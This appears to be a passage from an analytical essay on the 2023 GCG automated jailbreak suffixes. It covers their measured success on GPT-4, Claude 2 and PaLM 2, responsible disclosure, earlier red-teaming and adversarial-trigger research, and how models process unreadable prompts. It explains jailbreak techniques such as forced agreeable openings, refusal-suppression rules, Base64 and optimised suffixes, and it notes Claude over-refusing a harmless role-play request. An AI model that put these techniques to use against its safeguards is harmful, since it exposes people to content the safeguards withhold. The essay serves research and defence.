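The calculation omits the weaker of the two Vicuna suffixes, whose results Zou and colleagues do not list. Including it could only raise the expected figures, so the real shortfall for the OpenAI and Anthropic models is at least as large as the calculated one.

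The shortfall suggests that the suffixes tended to work on the same requests. On GPT-4, the three listed suffixes had 341 successes in total, but only 182 different requests succeeded with any of the four. The other 206 failed with all of them. Presumably the model refused some requests so weakly that almost any good suffix could get it to comply, and others firmly enough to withstand all four. An attacker who collected more suffixes of the same kind could then expect each one to work on fewer new requests than the last.

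For Claude 2, the overlap can be calculated exactly. The better of the two Vicuna suffixes never worked, so neither did the other, and all the successes came from the remaining two strings. One worked on 7 requests and the other on 5, but at least one of them worked on only 8, so both worked on 4. If their successes had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about a tenth of one request. Part of this overlap is unsurprising because the longer string contains the shorter one.

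The attack succeeded on Claude 2 for only eight of 388 requests, or 2.1%. If the requests are treated as a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The result is probably not a fluke, since Claude 2 refused every request without a suffix, but it hardly shows that the attack worked on Claude 2 in any practical sense. The rate for Anthropic's claude-instant-1 was much higher, at 47.9%, but that is a lighter model than Claude 2, so the gap may reflect more than a difference in generation.

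PaLM 2 needs separate treatment because of the eight replies per input. Four suffixes with eight replies each make up to 32 tries per request. If every try had the same independent chance $q$ of success, then

$$1 - (1-q)^{32} = 0.66$$

which gives $q \approx 0.033$. A 3.3% chance per try is enough to produce the 66% in the table. In practice some requests must be easier than others, and then the average chance per try is higher than 3.3%, because repeated tries on an easy request are mostly wasted. The figures for single suffixes lead to a similar conclusion. A rate of 36.1% over eight replies corresponds to about 5.4% per reply if all requests are equally hard, and to more if they are not.

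PaLM 2's 66% and GPT-4's 46.9% do not show that Google's model was easier to break, because GPT-4 gave one reply per input and PaLM 2 gave eight. With one reply, PaLM 2 might well have scored lower. The suffixes clearly had an effect, though. If the researchers also checked eight replies for each request without a suffix, as their description implies, then PaLM 2 refused in all of those replies, more than 3,000 in total. But the results do not show how often an ordinary user would have seen the effect.

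Chance also explains why only PaLM 2 in the second table has an observed figure above the expected one. When replies vary at random, a further attempt can succeed where an earlier one narrowly failed. Counting the unlisted Vicuna suffix could raise the expected figure to as much as 74%, so the observed 66% is unremarkable.

### The requests that held out

On GPT-3.5, all four suffixes failed on 52 requests. One of the researchers then reworded these requests, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. Slight rewording was apparently enough to make a suffix work.

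This is good evidence that an attacker with a little patience could get GPT-3.5 to attempt almost anything on the list. It is weaker evidence of the suffixes' effect, because Zou and colleagues do not report how often the reworded requests would have succeeded without a suffix. GPT-3.5 was sensitive to wording regardless, and rewording requests by hand was the kind of work the search was supposed to make unnecessary. Zou and colleagues did not repeat the rewording systematically on the other closed models, where they report only scattered successes.

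### Two sets of figures

The 2023 paper gives different success rates for the GPT models in its text and its table. The rates are 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in the text, but 86.6% and 46.9% in the table. The figures for PaLM 2 and Claude 2 match. The GPT-3.5 difference is only five requests out of 388, but the GPT-4 difference is 26, which puts the success rate above half in the text and below half in the table. Elsewhere in the text, the researchers describe the GPT-4 result as both "near 50%" and "over 50%".

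Both pairs of figures correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 388, so they may come from two counts of the same test, perhaps with a few doubtful replies judged differently. The table is the safer source because it lists the ensemble's results alongside those of the individual suffixes in it.

The figures from the text were the ones that spread. A reader commenting on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's post *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) quoted 87.9% and 53.6% from an article in The Register. SC Media's *Researchers find universal jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models* gave a third version, "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, which hides the large gap between the two models.

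### Models and products

The table gives success rates for models such as PaLM 2, while most people knew only the products built on them, such as Bard. A product's rate could be different, because a company can put other software between the user and the model, such as a filter that checks messages, and can change this software at any time without retraining the model.

Zou and colleagues gave no success rate for Bard. Their evidence that the attack could work on Bard is a screenshot, one of four in which a chatbot responds to a request for a plan to destroy humanity. The others show ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Llama 2-Chat. A screenshot proves that the attack can work, but not how many attempts it took. The suffixes also differ between products, so the screenshots alone do not show one suffix breaking several chatbots. The evidence for that is in the table.

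The replies in the screenshots are less alarming than the request. Bard named a few well-known types of catastrophe in general terms, listed ways to prevent them, and ended with a plan to help humanity, apparently because of some words in the suffix. Llama 2-Chat ended with a reminder that its answer was hypothetical. These replies probably count as successful attacks under the test's standard because the chatbots attempted the task, but it is hard to see what anyone could do with the answers.

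In many cases Claude's website gave no reply at all, and the researchers inferred that a content filter was checking the text before the model received it. They saw no such filter in the API. The rates in the table probably come from the API, because the researchers set the temperature for the Claude models, which is an API option. Visitors to the website would have had less success with the same strings.

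Zou and colleagues doubted that the filter was a strong defense. Attackers had already got past similar detectors for adversarial images by fooling the detector and the classifier together. The automatic attack almost always failed against Claude 2. To produce the screenshot that became the best-known picture of success against that model, one of the researchers first had to take a preliminary step by hand, which also seemed to get around the filter. Zou and colleagues concede that this could look like a return to manual jailbreaks, but reply that a program could probably learn to do it, though they had not built one.

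The evidence is strongest for ChatGPT, but even here the examples on the project's web page came from GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, and according to the page, the public site may behave slightly differently. The examples are fixed copies of real replies, which the team picked because they were vague or indirect enough to do little harm.

At least one outsider checked the claim on the day of publication. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported that he had tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT with his own tool and that it "worked exactly as described". This was a single informal trial, but it showed that an outsider could copy the string and get the effect without running a search or owning special hardware.

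### Disclosure and publication

The paper came out on Thursday 27 July 2023. The same day, Cade Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods earlier that week. *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, published by the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco research organisation where Wang worked, says that Meta was also told and that the companies had taken "preliminary measures" against the attack.

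The newsletter does not describe the measures. Blocking the strings in the paper would have been the quickest measure, and Zou and colleagues expected some of those strings to stop working soon. But the string Willison tried still worked on the day of publication, so the measures either came later or did not cover that string where he used it.

The short notice period is easier to defend because nobody knew of a repair that the companies could have finished with a little more time. Zico Kolter, the fourth member of the team, told Metz that there was "no obvious solution" and that anyone could create as many of these attacks as they wanted in a short time. A few more weeks would have let the companies block more strings, but probably would not have removed the weakness, which image researchers had failed to remove from their own models in about a decade.

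In their replies, none of the three companies disputed the result or announced a specific fix or a date for one. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, said the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and admitted that "there is more work to be done." He did not mention that Claude 2 had resisted almost every attempt. Hannah Wong, for OpenAI, thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks and said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal, for Google, said the company had built important guardrails into Bard and would continue to improve them.

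Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer" that could force the whole industry to rethink its guardrails. He added that if such discoveries kept coming, they might lead to legislation. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had helped test the model behind ChatGPT before its release, told Metz that the work showed how brittle the defences were.

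Some coverage claimed more than the measurements showed. Metz wrote that anyone could now use any leading chatbot to produce nearly unlimited amounts of harmful information. The Center for AI Safety said that the suffixes made "any model's safety controls fail", and named Claude among the models on which the attacks worked. Yet Claude 2 had refused about 98% of the requests with all four suffixes available, and GPT-4 had refused more than half. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) later found that suffixes of this type failed to transfer to many of the models they tested.

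The newsletter also used the paper to criticise Meta for letting anyone download Llama 2. Withholding Llama 2 would not have changed these results, because the suffixes in the transfer test came from Vicuna and Guanaco, which are based on the first LLaMA. The general argument is still reasonable, because the search needs a model with open weights, and one open model can put others at risk. Meta's position, as Metz summarised it, was that open release speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks.

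### The case for publishing in full

Zou and colleagues published their method, code and test requests. The techniques were straightforward to implement and similar ones had already appeared in the literature, so the researchers believed that any dedicated team seeking harmful output from language models would eventually have found them. They also thought releasing another kind of jailbreak would do little additional harm, at least for the time being, because manual ones were already circulating widely.

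The first part of this argument is strong because AutoPrompt had been public since 2020 and did almost as well on Vicuna. Withholding the paper would not have kept the idea secret for long.

The second part is less certain. A person has to devise each manual jailbreak, whereas the researchers stressed that a program can produce a virtually unlimited number of new strings. If that is right, the existence of manual jailbreaks does not quite show that an automatic supply adds little. The better reason to expect little harm in 2023 was that the chatbots could do little. Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon University that the direct harm from getting a chatbot to produce objectionable text might not be especially severe at the time, and that he was concerned about later systems that would act without human supervision.

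That concern was also the main reason for publishing. Companies were starting to connect language models to tools and let them act on text from the web, and the team wanted the weakness to be widely known before people came to depend on such systems. They suggested that it might limit the situations in which anyone should use language models at all. Fredrikson added that learning how to attack a system is often the first step towards a strong defence. Within months, other researchers, including Jain and colleagues, were using GCG to test defences.

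Metz reported that the team held back some of its suffixes to prevent widespread misuse. The paper's discussion quotes only fragments, although screenshots in its appendix show whole suffixes. Since the code was public, anyone with suitable hardware could use it to generate new ones. Withholding suffixes mainly protected against people who had neither the hardware nor the skill to generate their own.

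## Why testers had not tried strings like these

By July 2023, chatbot companies had been paying people to attack their models for at least a year. This practice, called red-teaming, is meant to find failures so that the companies can fix them. Anthropic alone had published almost 39,000 such attacks, but the suffixes still came as a surprise.

Whether the companies should have anticipated these strings depends on whether that means knowing they might exist, having one that worked, or testing and training models against them. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and at Google's sister company DeepMind mentioned computed nonsense strings in their red-teaming papers. But before Zou and colleagues, nobody seems to have published one that worked reliably on a chatbot trained to refuse. Both red-teaming projects deliberately left such strings out, for reasons that made sense at the time.

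### People attacking chatbots

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it "behave badly". At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted no more than four turns, and at the end the worker rated the attack from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful.

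Anthropic used the testers' choices between replies to train a reward model that scored replies for harmlessness, then used it to build safer assistants. One generated 16 replies and kept those with the best scores. Another was trained with reinforcement learning to produce replies that scored well. Larger versions of this second assistant were harder to attack than smaller ones, but it had learned about harm only from attacks that people had thought of.

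The task also favoured attacks that a person could explain. Before each one, workers wrote a short description of how they planned to attack the model. The instructions asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic. A string that worked for reasons the tester couldn't explain would hardly fit these requirements. The pay didn't encourage experiments with random strings either. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template with different words. The researchers counted these attacks as low-quality data, and they would probably have judged random typing the same way.

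Ganguli and colleagues knew that programs could compute adversarial text, but they noted that the results "often seem arbitrary and unintelligible to humans" and treated them as a different kind of attack from the ones they were studying. They also knew that their collection was incomplete. About 50 workers had produced some 80% of it, and nobody had asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained on Python code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, had found that the assistant would misbehave if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of this type. Role-play became one of the most common jailbreaks, and workers who had missed it were unlikely to come across anything as strange as a computed suffix.

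OpenAI had likewise collected rankings from labelers who tried to get around GPT-4's intended behaviour. Zou and colleagues looked at open models and what companies had disclosed about closed ones, and concluded that most of this training aimed at "natural" attacks, in which a person tries to trick the model by hand. They thought this was sensible because people were attacking chatbots that way.

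### Models attacking models

Human testers are slow and expensive, so DeepMind tried using a language model instead. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one copy of the model Gopher wrote questions for another copy that acted as a chatbot. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive text, then judged the replies. The researchers gave the first copy the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and let it continue. They collected half a million questions, about 13 times the number of Anthropic's attacks. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

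The program found phrases that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases that Perez and colleagues identified as most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 never appeared in an earlier set of conversations with paid human attackers. The human attackers' opening questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% of the questions Gopher wrote. Presumably people who want to provoke a rude answer expect rudeness to work, whereas the program was not guided by that expectation and often got offensive replies to harmless questions.

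But the program was also limited to ordinary language because of how it chose its words. At each step it ranked the possible next tokens by probability, kept the most probable ones until they added up to 95%, and picked at random from this set. However many questions it generated, it could never write a string in which even one token fell outside this set, and the suffixes of 2023 almost certainly contain several such tokens.

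Perez and colleagues also trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. With the most aggressive settings, over 40% of its questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The researchers penalised the question-writer for straying too far from how it wrote before this training, to keep it from settling on a single question. The penalty would also have discouraged it from writing gibberish.

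The researchers wanted well-formed questions that resembled what users might type, so they explicitly ruled out the "nonsensical character sequences" that a gradient-based search can find. Readable questions also make failures easier to learn from than nonsense strings do. When the chatbot told an offensive joke about dyslexic people, the researchers found that the joke occurred 546 times in the training data, where developers could delete it before training the next model.

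The end of the same paper, by contrast, takes an attacker's point of view. An attacker needs only one success, whereas a red team has to defend against every possible input. Adversarial inputs often transfer between models, so keeping a model's details secret may offer limited protection, especially if an attacker has another model that makes similar predictions. A company's own testers, however, have the model's gradients and can use them to guide an attack. Perez and colleagues encouraged others to develop such methods. This is close to what happened 17 months later, except that the people with the gradients were outsiders using open models. Even here, though, Perez and colleagues hoped for methods that would produce more realistic examples.

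### Two ways in which refusal training fails

Testers also had little theory to guide their search. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had proposed a theory earlier in July 2023 that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. In one attack, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, agreeable phrase. The phrase is harmless, so refusing to write it would go against the model's training to follow instructions. Once the model has written it, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation, because people who have just agreed enthusiastically rarely go on to decline. In another attack, the user sets style rules that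 forbid the usual wording of a refusal, such as apologies and the word "unfortunately".

Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective. When OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, the reinforcement learning maximised a sum of roughly this form:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)]$$

The first term is the reward for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second penalises the tuned model $\pi$ for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_0$. The third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text $z$ from the original training data. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. The training therefore trades safety against preserving the original model's behaviour, and Wei and colleagues argued that a larger model trained the same way would have the same conflict.

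Mismatched generalization arises because a model first learns from an enormous variety of text, while its refusal training covers far less, leaving some of its abilities uncovered. The clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 to read a request written in it, but had probably never seen an example of refusing one. The older GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand such requests, so this weakness came with GPT-4's greater ability.

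Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. The table shows the percentage of requests that the models answered on-topic. With only 32 requests, a single answer changes a figure by about three percentage points.

| Input | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3 | 0 |
| Model must begin with "Hello!" | 6 | 0 |
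| Model must begin with an agreeable phrase | 22 | 0 |
| Rules that exclude the usual refusals | 25 | 16 |
| The same rules, reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34 | 38 |
| A popular role-play prompt from a jailbreak website | 75 | 0 |
| A combination of several techniques | 94 | 81 |
| Any of the attacks tested | 100 | 100 |

The controls support the explanation. An agreeable opening worked better on GPT-4 than a neutral one, and reversing the rules about refusals removed their effect. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. Claude had apparently learned to refuse too broadly, because it rejected even a harmless request in the same role-play. Yet each of the 32 requests still succeeded with at least one other technique, so Anthropic seems to have fixed the failures it knew about and left many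 others.

The search for a suffix exploits the first weakness directly, because it aims to make the model open its reply agreeably. The second weakness fits the suffixes less well. A Base64 attack uses a specific skill, decoding, that refusal training didn't cover, but a computed suffix is not a coded message, and the request before it stays in plain English. Odd text was probably rare in refusal training, so the theory gives testers a reason to expect trouble with it, but no way to choose which odd text to try. Wei and colleagues noted that jailbreaks "tend to be human-interpretable", and left open whether someone with access to a model's weights could devise stronger ones.

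Their two types are still in use, though not as settled theory. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and adds that the reasons for these failures are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques the model can withstand individually.

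### What researchers knew about computed strings

Researchers who studied attacks on text had been finding strange strings since well before ChatGPT. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short token sequences that would cause the same error when added to any input. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a trigger cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does. In a reading test, another trigger led a model to answer 72% of "why" questions with the same violent phrase. A third made GPT-2 produce racist text after prompts unrelated to race. Finding the triggers required access to a model's weights, but they also worked on other models in every task the researchers tried.

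By 2019, researchers had published strings that were computed, universal and transferable. But GPT-2 had no refusal training, so the trigger made bad output more likely without having to overcome refusals.

Others treated the strangeness of these strings as a defect. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a way to find triggers that look natural to people and are therefore harder to notice. The same preference appears in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which gives "zoning tapping fiennes", one of the 2019 triggers, as an example of irregular text that simple rules can easily detect, and sets out to replace such triggers with sensible phrases. This is a reasonable aim if the attacker has to hide the trigger from a reader, but someone who wants a chatbot to answer his own forbidden question doesn't have to.

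In March 2023, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, proposed using such searches to check models before release. They pointed out that some failures are so counterintuitive that people would struggle to produce them by hand. Their method looks for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together. A function $\phi(x,o)$ scores how well the pair matches the failure the tester is looking for, such as a polite prompt with an abusive answer, and the program maximises

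$$\phi(x,o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The second term, with weight $\lambda$, makes sure that the model is likely to produce this output. If the tester fixes $o$ as an agreeable opening and drops $\phi$, maximising what remains is the same as minimising GCG's loss. Jones and colleagues, who did not have this use in mind, worked with the open models GPT-2 and GPT-J and looked for things like French prompts that lead to English text, or odd phrases after which the model names a particular senator. So the idea of auditing a model by computing strange inputs was public four months before the suffixes, and so was the evidence that such inputs could transfer to an OpenAI model, davinci-002.

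### Weak attacks or strong models?

The next attempt seemed to show that chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests were safe from such methods. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried two existing search methods on Vicuna, and the better one succeeded 8% of the time. Either Vicuna was robust, or the attacks were too weak to show that it wasn't.

To find out which, the researchers tested the attacks on problems that they knew had a solution. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, put every possible token sequence in front of it, or up to a million if there were too many to try, and recorded how GPT-2 continued. After "Barack", for example, it almost always continues with "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", the model may close the bracket instead. They chose rare continuations like this, with a probability of about one in a million, and checked whether the attacks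 could find any input that produced them. Brute force had already found such an input, so an attack could not have failed because there was none to find.

| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens (%) | Solved with ten times as many (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100 | 100 |
| ARCA | 11.1 | 30.6 |
| GBDA | 3.1 | 9.5 |

In tests on GPT-2, ARCA, the method that Jones and colleagues had introduced, missed almost nine out of ten solutions. It failed most of the time even with ten times as much text. The researchers ran these tests only on GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, but an attack that fails on an easy model is unlikely to do better on a harder one. ARCA's poor results on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence of how well Vicuna could resist attacks.

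They had a second reason for doubt. Some chatbots accept pictures, which the software converts into lists of numbers and feeds to the language model in the same way as the embeddings of tokens. One of the systems they attacked, Mini GPT-4, used Vicuna itself with its weights unchanged. With a computed picture, they could make all the systems they tested produce the toxic text they wanted, every time. The language model inside thus had inputs that broke it. A picture can supply numbers that match no real token, so this does not prove that a string of text could do the same. Carlini and colleagues called it a conjecture that better text attacks would succeed, and asked others to look for them. GCG confirmed it about a month later. (Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, from this project, are also on the current author list of the GCG paper.)

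A reader of this work in June 2023 would have had good reason to expect something like the suffixes. The researchers had noted that almost every existing test of harmlessness relied on cases that people had designed. But red teams needed an actual string to test, not just a conjecture, and the tools that might have produced a working one had just failed.

### Would more testers have found them?

A larger red team doing the same work would have produced more role-play and more clever stories, but no working suffixes, if three claims are true: people try inputs whose effect they can imagine, the strings that worked are not among those inputs, and trying strings blindly is hopeless.

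People did try text that looks like gibberish. Users had experimented with Morse code, and Wei and colleagues tested Base64 and a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. A request in Base64 looks at least as strange as a computed suffix to someone who can't read it, but the tester knows what it means and has a reason to think the model might understand it. People will try unreadable inputs, but only when they have some idea why they might work, and Anthropic made this a rule by requiring workers to describe their plan in advance.

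One objection to the second claim is that some suffixes are partly readable, so perhaps a person could have written something similar. One fragment that Zou and colleagues published seems to ask the model, in broken English, to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" somewhere. Asking a model to open its answer agreeably was also a well-known trick, and Wei and colleagues had explained why it works.

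People had already written the readable part. But simply telling Claude 1 to start with "Sure, here's" never worked, while the suffix found using Vicuna and Guanaco worked on more than a third of the same requests, so the idea a person would have had does not explain the difference. Testers knew what they wanted the model to say first, but had no way to find the text that would make it say that.

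As for blind trial, the huge number of possible strings does not settle the matter by itself. If a large enough share of them worked, a few thousand guesses would do. Suppose a share $d$ of all strings works. The chance that $N$ random guesses include at least one success is

$$1 - (1-d)^N$$

Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks. That many guesses would have an even chance of finding a working string only if at least one string in about 56,000 works. If one in a million works, the rarity that Carlini and colleagues chose for their test problems, the chance is just under 4%, and finding a working string would take a million guesses on average. At the rates Anthropic paid on Mechanical Turk, a million conversations would cost between $1.5 million and $1.9 million and take up to 100,000 hours of work.

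These figures are only an illustration, because nobody had measured $d$ for a chatbot trained to refuse. A program could make a million guesses fairly easily, and GCG evaluates about a quarter of that number in a single run. But people and programs that guess blindly also can't tell from the reply alone whether a failed string came close to working. If a change to the string raises the probability of an agreeable opening from one in a million to one in a hundred, the chatbot will still almost always refuse, usually in the same words. GCG measures the probability directly, so it can keep a change that helps a little and build on it. Someone writing a role-play jailbreak can at least learn from the wording of a refusal, but someone trying random tokens learns almost nothing from it.

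The argument therefore holds for the kind of testing that companies had described in public. Perez and colleagues had already increased the number of tests more than tenfold by using a model to write them, but the tests were all fluent questions, as intended. The argument doesn't rule out other ways the companies could have found the strings.

### The companies had their own weights

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the weights of their own chatbots, so they could have run a search directly on them, without relying on transfer from a smaller model. Perez and colleagues had said in early 2022 that access to gradients gave internal testers an advantage over outsiders. Outsiders had to wait for open chatbots that refused requests, such as Vicuna, which was released in March 2023, about four months before the suffixes were published in July.

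A company could have discovered that its model was vulnerable to such strings without GCG. AutoPrompt had been available since 2020, and it broke Vicuna's refusals almost every time once Zou and colleagues used it to search for strings that made the model begin its reply by agreeing. The defence that a search would probably have failed still has some merit. A company that used the best published methods in early 2023 might have got the same results as Carlini and colleagues on Vicuna, and could easily have taken them as good news.

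AutoPrompt did very well, while ARCA, a later relative, had done badly on Vicuna a month before in a test with a different goal. Carlini and colleagues began with a harmless conversation and tried to make the model produce particular toxic words that nothing in the conversation called for. Zou and colleagues began with a harmful request and needed the model only to start agreeing, since its ordinary helpfulness would then lead it to continue. When they tried to get exact harmful strings instead, which is closer to the earlier task, AutoPrompt did much worse on Vicuna. The tests differ in other ways too, so they don't isolate the cause, but they suggest that much of the progress between June and July came from choosing an easier goal, which red teams already knew about from manual jailbreaks.

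The companies had the weights, a usable algorithm and the right target, so some of them may have run a search and not published it. Ganguli and colleagues complained that organisations have strong reasons not to share what their red teams find, since the results can be offensive or embarrassing. The published papers can therefore show what researchers chose to leave out, but they can't rule out that someone inside a company tried a search.

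### The explanation Zou and colleagues gave

Under the heading "Why did these attacks not yet exist?", Zou and colleagues asked why earlier attempts had done worse, given that their own method was fairly straightforward and made small changes to published ones.

Most earlier attacks on text had tried to fool classifiers. Fooling a classifier by adding junk to the text proves little, because the junk may change the correct label. Zou and colleagues suspected that this objection to junk still influenced work on chatbots, where it no longer made sense, and that it partly explained why testers had not tried such strings.

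The record partly supports this. Some researchers worked to make triggers look natural, and Perez and colleagues excluded nonsense, although they gave a different reason. But Wallace and colleagues accepted unreadable triggers in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues stated that they made no effort to keep their attacks meaningful. Carlini and colleagues' attempt failed for other reasons, probably a weak search and a demanding target.

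Zou and colleagues also suggested that language models had only recently become powerful enough to make forbidden output worth extracting. DeepMind's figures suggest a related reason. In 2022 its chatbot gave offensive answers to 3.7% of the questions generated by another model, most of which were harmless. Testers who could get thousands of failures by asking ordinary questions had little reason to compute strange strings.

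## What the strings do inside a model

Calling the suffixes gibberish can mean that people can't read them, that a language model assigns them low probability, or that they have no meaning a model could use. These are separate claims. For example, GPT-4 can decode a Base64 request that most people can't read, and a list of common English words in random order is readable but very improbable as a sentence.

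### Readable in places

Besides the fragment that resembles an instruction about "Sure", Zou and colleagues discuss one that mentions a sentence, grammar and a colon without clearly asking for anything. Even this wording may not be accidental, since the target opening in the paper's main example is a single line that ends in a colon.

The near-instruction is surprising because the search doesn't reward good English. Zou and colleagues had the impression that suffixes computed on several requests and several models had more recognisable structure, though they call this anecdotal. This may be because an instruction in rough English can affect any model that has learned English, while exploiting a quirk of one model helps only on that model. Zou and colleagues also cautioned that the readable suffix may be just one of many possible suffixes.

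### Improbable text

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:N}) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)^{-1/N}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of an ordinary phrase probabilities of 1/10, 1/5, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, or about 4.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens at each step. If the four tokens of an odd string have probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/20,000, 1/5,000 and 1/10,000, the product is $10^{-15}$ and the perplexity is about 5,600. If a model considered all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary equally likely, every text would have a perplexity of 32,000.

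GCG's loss depends on the probability of the model's reply opening agreeably after the suffix, not on the probability of the suffix itself. Improbable strings vastly outnumber fluent ones, so the search will usually end with an improbable string, which has high perplexity. Filters that measure perplexity rely on this. But a model processes improbable tokens in the same way as any others, so text with high perplexity can still affect its output.

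### Odd text that models can use

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used GCG for a harmless purpose. They took 100 ordinary prompts and had Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to each. Then they searched for a different prompt that would make the same replies as probable as possible. To compare a computed prompt $p$ with the original $p^*$, they averaged over the $n$ replies $d_i$:

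$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

A value near zero means the two prompts have nearly the same effect. As a baseline, GPT-4 guessed the prompt from the replies.

One of the original prompts was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", scored 19.4, while the string found by the search, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", scored 3.7. The scores use natural logarithms, so a typical reply was about 40 times less probable after the search's string than after the original, and about 270 million times less probable after GPT-4's guess. These ratios apply to whole replies, and the difference per token is much smaller. GPT-4's guess scored worse partly because it left out the number, whereas the search's string included "két", Hungarian for "two".

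Melamed and colleagues call such strings "evil twins" of the original prompts. The search improved on GPT-4's guess for 92% of the prompts when it started from that guess, but for only 54% when it started from arbitrary text. The twins also worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating to 71 of the 100 twins on Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search, 75 on Google's Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

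The strange fragments in a twin contribute to its effect, along with meaningful words such as "aerate soil". When the researchers replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown token, the model's behaviour generally changed more with a twin than with an ordinary prompt. The strange fragments were not essential, though. The results were no worse when the researchers barred the search from using about 15,000 tokens that did not occur in a collection of English text. Rewarding the search for fluent text produced more readable prompts, but the version without this reward was closer to the original in 70% of cases.

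Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models could answer questions about a passage written this way. They shuffled the words of an ordinary passage, added exclamation marks, then searched for a string from which two small open models could reconstruct the original. They then gave other models the string and a question in plain English. Some passages gave facts about things that don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory. Others were easy arithmetic problems. The table shows average accuracy for five models not used in the search, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

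| Form of the passage | Invented facts (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled words with added characters | 54 | 27 |
| Computed string | 80 | 54 |

Models were twice as accurate on arithmetic with the computed strings as with shuffled words, so the strings are more than a jumble of keywords. They still depend on keywords, since searches that could not use words from the original did much worse. Duan and colleagues also removed tokens one at a time and measured the change in the model's final layer. Removing words from the original usually changed it more than removing other tokens. They conclude that models pick out the relevant words and infer how they fit together, with help from the question that follows. This is compatible with the earlier result on evil twins, because the odd tokens can still matter even if they matter less than the original words.

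Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions that they had rewritten as odd strings, leaving the answers in plain English. These models won 49.7% of comparisons with models trained on the ordinary instructions. Models can learn a lot from the answers alone, which makes this result less striking. On benchmark questions, the largest model scored 0.75 after training on odd instructions, 0.76 after ordinary ones and 0.63 after empty ones.

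Text can therefore be unreadable and improbable and still have a meaning that a model can use. But a jailbreak suffix may not have the meaning of an ordinary instruction, because the search for one aims only to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, whereas the search for a twin aims to imitate a readable prompt. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) also cites evidence that models often process computed prompts through different internal pathways than comparable natural text, so two prompts can produce similar replies in different ways.

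### A direction that tracks refusal

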